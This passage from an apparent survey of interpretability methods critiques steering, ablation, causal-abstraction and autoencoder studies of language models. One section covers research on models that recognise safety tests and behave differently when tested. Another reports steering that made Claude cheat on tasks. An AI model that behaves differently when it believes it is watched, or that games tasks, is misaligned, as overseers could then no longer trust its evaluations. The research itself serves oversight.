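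### Paper losses and output languages

A variable can also be readable where steering has almost no effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. They computed a direction for this distinction in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version had the higher value along this direction 91 percent of the time on new matched pairs of the same kind, and 81 percent of the time on prompts that asked for a bet.

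Steering along the direction left the median bet unchanged at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale up to 1,000, whether the researchers steered toward "settled" or toward "on paper". If the direction controlled the bets, the two kinds of steering should have had opposite effects. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction also did not predict the difference in bets (correlation 0.07).

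Walsh and Barkett tested only addition, in one layer and at the last token, and did not compare the results with those for random directions. Without steering, the two versions of the betting prompts differed by 137 along the direction. If that figure uses the same unit vector as the steering, which ranged from −50 to 150, only the largest steering strength exceeded that difference. The edit also left earlier tokens unchanged, so later attention heads could still use them to get information about whether the loss was settled. The study therefore shows only that adding the direction at one place had little effect on the bets. To show that Gemma's bets don't depend on the variable, the researchers would have to remove it from both versions of each prompt and check whether the bets still differ as before.

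*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) both adds and removes directions to study which language a model writes in. For each layer, Srivastav found the principal component that best separated sentences in two languages, then measured steering in multiples of the natural gap between the languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering layer 18 by five times this gap made English prompts produce text that was 99 percent Chinese characters, compared with 3 percent for random directions of the same size. At the best layers, two or three times the gap was enough to switch the language and keep the text fluent.

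Removing the direction had a much narrower effect than adding it. Responses to Chinese prompts were normally 89 percent Chinese characters, and removing the direction in early or middle layers didn't change this. Removing it in the last layer lowered the figure to 18 percent, and the model mostly wrote English. Srivastav infers that the model's representation of language is partly redundant, since removing one direction didn't fully suppress the language, especially in Spanish.

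The null results in earlier layers could have causes other than redundancy. Later layers might have restored the missing value from other dimensions or other tokens, or the chosen component might not be the one the model uses at that depth. No later layer can restore a value removed after the last layer, but an edit there acts almost directly on the scores for Chinese and English words, so it reveals little about which layers determine the language. Srivastav also used random directions as a control only for steering, not for removal. The switch to English makes general damage less likely, but steering the last layer often produced repetitive text, so a matched control for removal would be better evidence.

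### Emotion vectors

Li and colleagues note that the claim that one direction mediates refusal rests on both adding and erasing that direction. Claims about emotions more often rest on addition alone. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model between joy and anger and concluded that the directions are "actively involved in the model's emotion-generation process". Steering can't establish this, and here steering toward anger mostly produced incoherent profanity. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) has better controls. It also tested random and orthogonal directions of matched size, and these did not reproduce the effect of its emotion vectors. This supports the claim that the effect is specific to the emotion vectors, but not that the model uses them when it isn't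 being steered.

The most prominent claim concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the model's developer, found directions for 171 emotion concepts. They described emotional behavior as "mediated by underlying abstract representations of emotion concepts". According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), their causal evidence comes from steering. Adding the "desperation" vector made the model more likely to cheat on tasks, and so did subtracting the "calm" vector, which is still addition, with a negative α. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic describes these representations as causally influencing behavior and cites steering and correlations. In one such correlation, the desperation signal rose as the model repeatedly failed a task and dropped when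 it found a way to cheat.

Peiris argues that the vectors may instead track situations, such as having few options left, which people describe in emotional language. On this account, the signal drops because the model has found a way forward, and steering works because the vector partly overlaps with the representation of the situation. Peiris proposes applying the emotion probes to episodes in which the model concealed its actions, to see whether they miss something other features detect. This would test what the vectors cover, but to test whether cheating depends on them, researchers could hold the desperation value at its usual level while the model keeps failing and see whether it cheats less. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a different objection, that representing emotion concepts does not amount to having functional emotions unless those representations also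 reorganize the model's processing.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing directions in two small Qwen2.5 models that classified text as positive or negative. The study computed directions for eight emotions, which together span seven dimensions. Removing all seven dimensions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points.

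That comparison is unfair, because activations have much larger components along the emotion directions than along random ones. In the smaller model, removing the emotion directions changed 4.7 percent of the activations' squared length, while removing random dimensions changed 0.8 percent. When Khan and colleagues scaled down the emotion removal to match the size of the random removal, it lowered performance by only 2.4 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On movie reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The same caution applies to the BERT experiments, whose random controls matched the number of directions removed but not the size of the change.

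Squared length grows with the square of the edit, so matching the size of the edits meant removing only about 40 percent of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20 percent in the larger. The comparison tests whether emotion directions matter more than random ones at equal size, but doesn't measure how much the model depends on them in total. The seven dimensions contained 41 to 67 percent of the squared length of a direction fitted to positive and negative sentiment, so removing emotion also removed much of the sentiment signal. Khan and colleagues don't claim to have found a distinctly emotional mechanism.

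### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Developers want to know whether models behave well in safety tests only because they recognize the tests. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers inhibited fourteen vectors that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt called a scenario fictional and the other called it real. In another, one prompt described the model as being tested and the other described it as talking with a user.

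The researchers inhibited each vector by steering in the opposite direction at every token. If the value along a vector is 2 and the edit subtracts 10, the result is −8, not 0. The edit can therefore do more than remove suspicion, and put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. The researchers chose the strength for each case to make the effect as large as possible without garbling the text.

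On 100 prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, unedited Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, and more than 80 percent of the time it mentioned being tested. Inhibiting any of the vectors made these mentions less frequent. Misbehavior rose to between 0 and 5 percent for most vectors, and to at most 8 or 9 percent. In a second test it rose to a few percent, and in a third it stayed at zero. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random autoencoder features at the same strength, which reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehavior. Random features are a better control than random directions, which may have little effect on the model's later computation. However, the random features matched the size of the other features but not of the four contrast vectors.

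The control makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though Anthropic notes that in one case the edit may have impaired the model's reasoning. The control can't rule out that a vector mixes awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well. Neither the steering nor the control shows that awareness of tests keeps the unedited model from misbehaving.

Anthropic examined that question separately, using correlations in an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' natural activity predicted misbehavior weakly, but better than chance. This could mean that the features normally play a small role in causing misbehavior, or only that they accompany something else that does. A removal test would fix each feature at its average activity in ordinary conversations and measure how often the model then misbehaves.

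Hua et al. (2026) avoid part of this uncertainty in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training the behavior into a model themselves. The model learned to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during evaluation than in deployment. Steering then made it write code in evaluations as it would in deployment. They computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so they could not have fitted the vector to the new behavior. This is good evidence that steering can suppress a response to being tested. However, the trained model may still recognize evaluations through other directions, which the added vector overrides.

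## Testing whether later computation uses the edited value

Steering can make a model act as if it were deployed either by changing its representation of the situation or by overriding that representation later. The output may be the same in both cases, so researchers have to check what the model computes from the edited value. Suppose a researcher believes a network adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then adding c. An edit that changes S from 3 to 9 should make the output 12 when c is 3 and 19 when c is 10. An edit that only pushes the output toward 12 would give the wrong result when c is 10.

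### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables and states which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable. An interchange intervention replaces a variable's value in a base run with its value from a source run, in both the algorithm and the network. In the network, this is activation patching. Suppose the algorithm adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third number, c. If the base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6, swapping in S = 9 from the source and keeping c = 3 from the base makes the algorithm's output 12. Without the swap, the base and source outputs are 6 and 15, so a network that outputs 12 after the swap has not just copied the source run's answer.

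Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an edit to the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding edit to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation must hold for every edit in the chosen set.

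Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so in the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues used interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100 percent. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. Two intermediate variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 swaps, and the network fails six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 percent. Training on the swaps raised this to 100 percent without changing the network's ordinary answers.

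The baseline for this measure can be high. If a variable has two equally common values, half of all random swaps insert the value that was already there, so an edit that does nothing scores at least 50 percent. Accuracy is more informative when measured only on swaps that should change the output.

Even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't show how the network computes its answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under corresponding edits does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. Consider a network with two hidden units, s = a + b and t = a + b + c, whose output is t. It computes t directly from the inputs and never uses s. A researcher can still describe its state with the coordinates s and r = t − s, and swap s while holding r fixed. Because t = s + r, this swap also changes t directly. For the inputs above, the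 base run has s = 3, t = 6 and r = 3. Changing s to 9 makes t equal 9 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. This works for any numbers, so interchange accuracy is 100 percent, even though the network never adds c to s.

If the algorithm instead multiplied S by c, no linear change of coordinates would make the swaps work for all inputs, but a nonlinear one would, as long as s isn't zero. With t = s × c, the researcher can hold r = t/s fixed while swapping s, which gives the right product every time. The more flexible the coordinates, the more of the algorithm the edit itself can compute in place of the network.

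### When the alignment map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. An alignment map is the reversible function that converts activations into the coordinates a researcher swaps. They showed that if this map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

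- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.

Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activation, compute the output the algorithm would give after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output.

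Their experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. One used the indirect object identification task and an algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was near 100 percent in Pythia models with random weights, which contain no information about names or English. It was also high in the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Pythia-410m began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Orthogonal linear maps, the kind that DAS uses, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

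Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Early work in 2021 implicitly assumed that each variable has its own neurons, and DAS assumes that each has its own linear subspace. Without the linear assumption, which may fail for some variables, there is no accepted limit on how complex the map between activations and variables may be. Researchers had the same argument about probes and didn't resolve it, since a sufficiently powerful probe can learn a task that the model doesn't perform.

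### Generalization and linear maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that it makes causal abstraction empty. They compare the argument to an old objection in the philosophy of mind, that any physical system carries out any computation under a loose enough mapping. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some map implements it in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network reliably. But they think the match explains the network's behavior only if it also predicts what the network will do on new inputs and after further training. They expect it to do so only when the variables correspond to something native to how the network works. As evidence that such predictions are possible, they cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

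Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low because the map had memorized facts about particular activations. Some maps were also hard to learn. For one algorithm in a simpler task, accuracy stayed around 50 percent even with a nonlinear map, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity.

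An account can predict the output correctly on new inputs and still be false. In the network that computes t directly, the false account predicts correctly for every set of numbers, and its predictions fail only when someone changes the network. If training altered how s is computed, the account would predict a different output, but the output would stay the same because no later computation uses s.

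The linear restriction doesn't solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues tested a rule that Pythia-1b doesn't follow. Under this rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Swaps made with the kind of map they had used for the carry in addition still shifted the verb as the rule predicts. The map did this by joining a direction that separates the subjects by gender to one that changes the verb's number.

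They proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. Unlike the dormant directions described earlier, the controlling direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The edited activation may therefore resemble ones the model produces naturally on other prompts, so a check for unnatural activations could miss the problem.

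The plots of the two learned coordinates offer a better check. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, even without an edit. For the gender rule, the prompts differed along one diagonal while the verb depended on the other. A researcher can use such plots to check whether unedited inputs already have the values the hypothesis assigns them, in the coordinates that affect the output.

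### Editing a running state

The test is most convincing if the edit contains no information about the next operation, so that the network itself has to combine the edited value with that operation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed such a test by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order.

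The experiment used two sets of rules, the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8, which describes the symmetries of a square. The states of Q8 are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. The symbol is visible, and the sign is the hidden bit. Each move multiplies the current state from the left. Because ij = k but ji = −k, reversing the order of the moves i and j flips the sign of the result.

The edit reverses the hidden bit of the current state. The researchers changed the layer 12 activation at the token where the model has written that bit, without changing the text. They subtracted the average activation for the current state from the average for the opposite state, and added only the part of this difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional activation space. If the state in the text is k, the model should continue from −k after the edit, so the move i should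 lead to j instead of −j.

The next hidden bit agreed with the edited state in 80 percent of cases in Q8 and 91 percent in D8. Edits in equally many random dimensions, or in dimensions at right angles to the chosen ones, gave about 2 percent, meaning that the model almost always continued from the original state. These controls match the number of dimensions but not necessarily the size of the change, so two further tests are more informative:

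- In the move-swap test, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. From −k, the move i leads to j, but the move j leads to −i. The same edit therefore has to produce a positive sign after one move and a negative sign after another, which a constant push toward one sign cannot do. The model gave the bit that fits the actual move more often than the bit that fits the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.
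- In the conflicting-continuation test, they inserted an activation from a real run that was in the desired state but would have reached the opposite bit next. If the activation had carried that next bit with it, the model would have copied it. Instead, the model applied the current run's move in 80 percent of cases in Q8 and 90 percent in D8.

The model thus used the edited value as an input to its next step. One dimension was enough for the full effect in Q8, and two were enough in D8. Results in Mistral-7B were at least as strong, with agreement of 93 and 94 percent.

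The next state matched the edit's predicted effect above chance only when the model had been trained to write each state. In the original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers, agreement was at chance, even though a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token, where the bit is printed. In these tests, the researchers had supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the model trained to write states produced them itself, and the researchers kept only runs that were correct up to the edit, agreement was 66 percent in Q8 and 90 percent in D8. The final answer followed the edited state in 72 and 85 percent of these runs, respectively.

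### The route from the edited token

Shih and colleagues then blocked attention connections one at a time to find how the edit reaches the next state. They measured selectivity, the probability of following the edited state minus the probability of following the original one. In Q8, blocking a single layer 22 connection from the hidden-bit token to the position where the model predicts the next bit lowered selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035, a 94 percent reduction. Blocking a similar connection from the visible part changed almost nothing. In D8, the same layer 22 connection accounted for only 24 percent of the selectivity. A fixed set of four connections together accounted for an average of 68.7 percent across ten samples of the data, more than nearly all random sets of four.

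The edit may also have acted through other routes, despite the 94 percent figure. A selectivity near zero means that the model's predictions matched the edited and original states about equally often. With the connection blocked and no edit, the model still predicted the next bit correctly 82 percent of the time. If the edit acted only through this connection, edited runs with the connection blocked should have matched the original state about 82 percent of the time too. The unedited model's accuracy also shows that it can usually predict the next bit without the connection, perhaps because other heads can still read the moves and the written state. The connection carries much of the edit's effect, but these results don't establish that ordinary predictions depend on it.

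Similar evidence is beginning to appear for models without special training. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as one about an event that runs from January 13 to March 13. The model had to infer the two-month gap and add it to May to complete a second period of equal length starting on May 13. The researchers averaged activations over all combinations of the three months to isolate the part of the last token's activation that depends jointly on the first two months. In the middle layers, this part was organized by the gap between those two months. Removing it around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, and removing it at layer 15 also prevented a later representation of the answer from forming.

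The parts for the other two pairs of months were organized just as clearly by the gap between the months, but removing them had little effect. If the model uses the inferred gap as a number to add, raising it by one month should move the answer one month later, whatever the third month is. Arora and colleagues report that a relation inferred from hours transfers to months, which would be hard to explain as a push toward a particular answer.

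### Function vectors

A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as translation, that a prompt would normally demonstrate with examples. Researchers build one by identifying a few attention heads whose outputs help most with the task and averaging those outputs over prompts with correct examples. Shih and colleagues asked whether adding such a vector recreates the activation that correct examples produce.

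They began with the Q8 model, where they could compare the vector with the known edit to the hidden bit. Steering with function vectors produced the desired next state in 64.3 percent of cases, not far below the direct edit's 80 percent. But steering changed the activation in a mostly different way. The median cosine similarity between the two edits was 0.254, and only 6 to 13 percent of the steering edit's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

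For ordinary language tasks, they selected one setting per model in which steering worked well. Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a query. A shuffled version paired the same words wrongly, for instance "dog" with "gato". The researchers edited the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured how much the log probability of the right answer rose relative to an alternative.

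The reference edit copies the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. Since this includes the final layer, the edit reproduces the correct prompt's next-token prediction, so its effect is close to the total effect of unshuffling the examples. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the reference edit's effect, averaged over 64 prompts.

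| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural change, enlarged to the vector's length | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction, same length | 17.5% | −31.6% |

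At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. That natural change is small partly because the two prompts contain the same words. The effect was specific to the right function vector in Llama, but in Qwen several other directions worked at least as well, including the vector for a different task.

Copying the natural activation at one layer measures its PIE, which was less than 2 percent of the reference in both models. So the last token's activation at that layer mediates almost none of the examples' normal effect. Steering can't have worked by recreating that activation, because the activation itself barely changes the answer. In the unedited model, the relevant information may not yet have reached the last token at that layer, because the heads that supplied the steering vectors are in later layers than the ones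 where the researchers added them.

Later layers could still convert the added vector into the state that correct examples normally produce, so that steering and correct examples rely on the same computation from that point on. Shih and colleagues tested whether this conversion happens early by adding a vector and subtracting it again at a later layer. If the model had already turned the vector into something else, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all fourteen steering directions they tested, across four tasks, subtraction removed the task-specific effect until late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

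This is evidence against an early conversion into a separate, lasting state, but the test could give the same result if the model were using the vector in the normal way. The vector is an average of what certain later heads write. If the natural state includes that direction, later layers might read the added vector just as they normally read those heads' output. Subtracting it would then remove the effect. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state could also be at other tokens, spread over several activations, or built in later layers.

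Another of their experiments makes it less likely that the vector represents "the correct answer" in a form that later computation could attach to either of two labels. They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then reversed the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93.3 percent of cases and Llama in 70.3 percent. If the vector represented the correct answer in that form, reversing the assignment should have reversed the effect of steering, but it did not.

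### A route shared by several steering methods

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering vectors for refusal affect later components. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes. About 10 percent of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85 percent of the effect on the model's choice of words.

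The researchers also compared vectors from three sources in Gemma and Llama: differences between average activations, training to predict refusing or complying text, and training to prefer one kind of response over another. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet when circuits of different sizes were compared, the larger one contained about 90 percent or more of the smaller one. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10 percent.

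The steering vectors mostly changed what attention heads copied rather than where they attended. When Cheng and colleagues froze every attention pattern at its unsteered value, steering became only 8.83 percent less effective on average. Freezing the value vectors that the heads copy made steering 64 percent less effective. Inflated DAS effects, by contrast, depended heavily on changes in attention.

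Although such different vectors share a route, it may not be the model's own route to refusal. The circuits contain the connections that steering changes, and the study didn't compare them with the connections that produce refusal in unedited runs. The researchers added all three vectors at the same layer to change the same behavior. If the later layers respond strongly to one kind of change there, all three methods will tend to produce vectors that make that change, whether or not the model ever makes it by itself. In the three-neuron network, different steering vectors with a large component along h2 would all act through the connection from h2 to the output, which carries no signal on ordinary inputs.

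The small role of attention patterns may also be specific to steering. Steering leaves the prompt's words unchanged, but harmful and harmless requests contain different words, so heads may attend to different places. Researchers could trace the connections that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in unedited runs and check how many belong to the steering circuit. They could then run harmful prompts while holding the steering circuit's connections at their values from matched harmless prompts. If refusals became much rarer, natural refusal would depend on at least part of that circuit. If refusals continued, the model would have another way to refuse, though it might be a backup that matters only when the circuit is blocked.

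## Whether behavior can single out one direction

Quite different vectors can all steer refusal, so their effects alone can't show which of them, if any, is the direction the model itself uses. Hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Someone who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up has to put both in the same class, and would need a magnet to tell them apart. Facts that are the same across the whole class, such as the filings' weight, can still be identified without a magnet.

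### Adding what later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering always leaves such a class. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each logit per unit of change in each coordinate of the activation. To first order, steering with αv changes the logits by αJv. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Adding any of these to the steering vector makes no difference, because

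J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h1 and h2, and the output is y = h1. Adding (1, 0) raises y by 1, and so does adding (1, 1), (1, −3) or (1, 10), even though (1, 10) is at an angle of 84 degrees to (1, 0). Every vector of the form (1, β) has the same effect on y, so no steering experiment that measures only y can distinguish between them.

The size of the class depends on what the researcher measures. For a single logit difference, the null space contains every direction perpendicular to the gradient, so it has 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. If the researcher records all the logits, there are far more outputs than dimensions, and the null space may be empty, though Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that it isn't.

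Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space doesn't test this assumption. They counted the dimensions in which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts, found at most 63 in Llama and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. That method would wrongly class the dormant neuron h2 in the three-neuron network as having no effect. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 199 dimensions, so the method would put at least 95 percent of Llama's dimensions in the null space regardless of which dimensions the later layers use. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two kinds of null space coincide.

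### Similar scores and the missing control

They also tested the claim by steering both models toward five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector was an average difference over 50 prompt pairs, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend. Classifiers scored the trait in the models' responses. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The researchers count anything below 0.2 as equivalent.

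Some results did not meet that standard. With 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten averages were between 0.24 and 0.29. In a test on several kinds of prompts, some differences reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these to noisier classifier scores, but their measure divides by the standard deviation, so noise alone shouldn't raise it.

A finding of no difference also needs a positive control, meaning evidence that the experiment could have detected a difference. Here, that would be the effect of steering compared with no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably shifted the traits, but they show the unsteered scores only as the starting points of curves on a graph, and all their effect sizes compare one steered condition with another. If steering moved a trait by only 0.15 standard deviations, a difference of 0.13 between two steered conditions would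 be nearly as large as the whole effect.

The random additions were also a weak test because they had length 1, while the steering vector's length depended on the averages. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to one of length 10 turns the longer vector by less than 6 degrees.

In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the addition as long as the steering vector and measured the logits directly. The addition moved the logits 54 to 105 percent as far as steering had, so it clearly affected the later layers. They emphasize that the addition moved the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did, by a ratio of about 0.7 in Qwen. But replacement is a larger edit, because the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times as long as either one. If the logits moved in proportion to the size of the edit, the ratio would be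 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is close to Qwen's. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68. The classifiers may still have given similar scores because the extra changes in the logits didn't consistently favor either end of a trait. In that case, the vectors are equivalent in their effect on the classifier's scores, but not on the model's output as a whole.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each average difference with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. They consider the −0.54 for sentiment in Llama the most striking case. However, a principal component's sign is arbitrary, and reversing it would give 0.54. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions could also produce similar sentiment scores because neither has much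 effect.

*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) compares two directions for empathy, one computed as the model reads and one from its responses. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity was 0.20, and removing either one had no effect on the judged score for cognitive empathy relative to removing random directions. Comparing only the two edited conditions could make the directions seem equivalent, when the scores were similar because neither removal had an effect.

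The best evidence that different vectors can steer similarly comes from Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They compared steering with no steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, using vectors computed from seven kinds of prompts. All seven kinds moved the logits toward the intended answer on average, and none was clearly best. Yet vectors computed from the same examples with different prompts had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because repeated samples of at least 200 examples for one kind of prompt gave vectors with similarities above 0.99.

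Even these vectors are equivalent only on average. Steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way, so equal averages could hide different effects on particular prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. Such behaviors may have no single correct direction.

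A stronger design combines several edits with both kinds of control. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) studies whether a robot-control model's turning depends on a direction that encodes externally imposed rotation. The researchers added, removed and swapped the direction, and compared the results with those for 20 random directions scaled to the same size. They also steered along a direction for the target's position, to check that an edit at the same token could change the turn.

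### Directions that steering cannot separate

The effects of swaps and removals also depend on how activations vary naturally, so Venkatesh and Kurapath overstate the case when they conclude that any method that checks its claims only against the model's output has the same limitation. In the two-dimensional example, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 1) have the same effect on y. Swaps use directions scaled to length one. If the source activation differs from the base by (Δ1, Δ2), swapping along (1, 0) changes y by Δ1, and swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes it by (Δ1 + Δ2)/2.

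| Difference between the runs | Total effect on y | Swap along (1, 0) | Swap along (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, −4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing a direction from both runs reduces the difference in y between them by the amount in that direction's column. Unlike the effect of steering, the effects of swaps and removals along (1, 1)/√2 depend on how natural activations vary along h2, even though y itself does not depend on h2.

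As the bottom row shows, swaps can't separate the two directions either if h1 and h2 always change by the same amount. Prompts that change h1 alone would separate them, if such prompts exist. In the three-neuron network, no input changes h1 without also changing h3, so swaps couldn't separate the misleading direction from h3.

Reading an activation also depends on natural variation, so a probe can distinguish directions that steer equally well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions proportional to

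(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the average difference between two classes, Σ describes how activations spread within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ favors directions along which the classes overlap little, while a very large λ gives the average difference itself. The researchers compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally.

In three models, the best directions for reading truthfulness or sentiment separated the classes with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, while the average difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had 21 to 64 percent of the average difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it had 99 to 111 percent, and Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of this near-equality to their use of different texts for reading and steering.

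### Whether autoencoder features are unique

Researchers sometimes take directions from the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing one by hand. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features form a complete list of indivisible units. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Some features made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already had a similar one. Others improved it, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed information.

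Larger autoencoders also combine features that smaller ones keep separate, so they aren't simply more complete. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each color and shape, with two active for any object. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favors the nine because the training objective penalizes active features. To test whether "blue" mediates an answer, a researcher could swap the "blue" feature in the small autoencoder for another color. The larger one has no separate feature for blue, and turning off "blue square" removes both the color and the shape.

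Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The parts accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the feature directions, so the breakdown is only approximate. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and left open whether better methods could find a unique set of units.

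Experiments on the model can test a particular way of dividing an activation into features. If swapping the color part of an activation changes answers about color but not about shape, later layers can use color separately, whichever features the autoencoder found. Labels that describe the features well aren't enough to show this. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically generated descriptions scored well even on random structure.

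### Whether circuits are unique

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether behavior can single out one circuit, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network by itself, and 85 of them gave the right answer on all inputs.

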